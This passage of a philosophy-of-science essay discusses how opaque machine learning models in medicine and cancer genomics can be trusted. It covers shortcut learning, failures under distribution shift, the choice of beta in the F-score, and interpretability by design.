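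Real systems have failed in comparable ways. A network that replaced part of a climate model lost its accuracy when sea-surface temperatures rose by more than four degrees, beyond anything in its training data. Grote cites a study of networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy, though many of the networks relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. In Thailand, a network that had outperformed specialists during training could not grade many eye photographs because of poor lighting in a hospital. The ungraded photographs at least alerted the staff to a problem, whereas a network that relies on shoulder position gives no such sign.

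Grote concludes that the comparison with drugs breaks down, since a drug's effects usually carry over from one hospital to the next, while a classifier may fail in another hospital in the same city. He notes, however, that philosophers dispute how well the results of drug trials carry over. A reliabilist could fairly answer that a few dozen scans were never good evidence about the new machine. But then a model is only ever reliable for certain conditions, and someone has to know which conditions matter. Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that the theory does not settle how the different kinds of evidence fit together or for what range of cases they establish reliability. The theory works best where conditions are stable and people keep checking the results, and it gives much less support to predictions about a hotter climate or a new hospital.

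### Explaining tumours and sorting them

Humphreys worried that opaque representations could push people out of the centre of science, a broader concern than whether to trust a label. Ratti restates this as a loss of epistemic control. Scientists have this control to the extent that they can establish whether a tool meets their field's standards and trace how it works. Ratti offers two replies to the worry.

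His first reply is that opacity harms some scientific goals more than others. In cancer genomics, biologists want to explain a tumour by its mechanism, meaning the genes, molecules and processes involved and how they are organised. Machine learning models tend to perform better with more features, but each added feature makes such an explanation harder to extract. Biologists also sort tumours into molecular types, however, and they can compare these groups with clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the model formed the groups.

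The second reply is that representations are only one part of a machine learning system. People define the problem, gather the data and decide what counts as success. A common measure of success combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of tumours found:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

Someone has to choose β, and the choice can determine which classifier wins. Suppose that 100 patients in a test set have tumours.

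| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F with β = 2 | F with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finds 90 tumours and raises 60 false alarms | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| B finds 63 tumours and raises 7 false alarms | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

A is better with β = 2, which gives recall more weight, while B is better with β = 0.5. People can decide whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm without being able to interpret any of the classifier's activations.

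The first reply is right about sorting tumours, where laboratory measurements provide an independent check. It is less convincing for a classifier whose labels nobody can check until years later, because a shortcut could go unnoticed until then. The second reply shows that people control a good deal, but not what the network learns. The developers of the pneumonia classifier could have chosen β carefully and still not known about the hospital cue. Ratti himself claims only partial control, and he adds a qualification that weakens his first reply. Because opaque models sort well but explain poorly, they may lead biologists to care more about sorting and less about mechanisms. Scientists would then keep control partly by giving up goals that their tools do not serve.

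### Models that people can read

Grote also judges opacity by the purposes it obstructs. The two he names in medicine are making sure that a model works beyond its training data and helping doctors make good decisions with it. If a radiologist disagrees with a classifier's output for a scan and doesn't know what that output was based on, she has little basis for overruling or accepting it.

His preferred remedy is interpretability by design, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has championed. Developers build a model that people can follow instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. In the strong version, they use only simple models, such as short decision trees or logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get a probability. Grote doubts that this is feasible in medicine. A logistic regression on a colour photograph, for example, has a separate weight for every number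 in the pixel array. Anyone can read the weight for the green value in row 90, column 40, but that point may show a tumour in one image and healthy tissue in the next.

Grote defends a moderate version, which combines a deep network with components that people can interpret. His example is a mammogram network by Barnett and colleagues that incorporates the way radiologists reason from cases. If a radiologist knows which earlier spot the network compared with a suspicious one, she can look at both and judge whether the comparison is sensible. She still needs evidence that the network compares the spots by their shape or margin, as she does, and not by some pattern she cannot see.

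Interpretable models have drawbacks too. Rudin denies that they must be less accurate, but the recent advances in medical image analysis came from deep networks. In one study that Grote cites, people struggled to spot errors even in fairly simple interpretable models because they had too much information to take in. Doctors know of no reliable biological marker for many diseases, so link uncertainty can remain even when they can see that a model relies on a certain measurement, because they may not know whether that measurement has anything to do with the disease.

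Interpretability by design is most useful where doctors are about as good as the model and can dispute its reasoning, as in reading mammograms. It is less useful where a model uses more variables than anyone can weigh, as in predicting kidney failure from health records. In those cases, doctors have to rely more on testing how well the model performs.

### Learning from failures

Schliesser pointed out in 2026 that opacity also makes it harder to learn from failures. A record of reliability shows how often a classifier was wrong, but not why. When Deep Patient did badly on diabetes, its developers could propose an explanation, but they could not identify the part of the network responsible. By contrast, if an equation for blood pressure gives salt too much weight, a doctor can find the faulty coefficient and correct it.

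Opacity does not always make it hard to learn from a failure. The trouble in Thailand came from the lighting, which people could discover and improve without looking inside the network. Learning from a failure is harder when the cause lies in what the network has learned. The developers of the pneumonia classifier could cover the metal tokens in every X-ray and retrain it, but it might then recognise the hospital by some other mark. They would have to test it on patients from a third hospital to find out whether they had removed the fault or only the cue they knew about.
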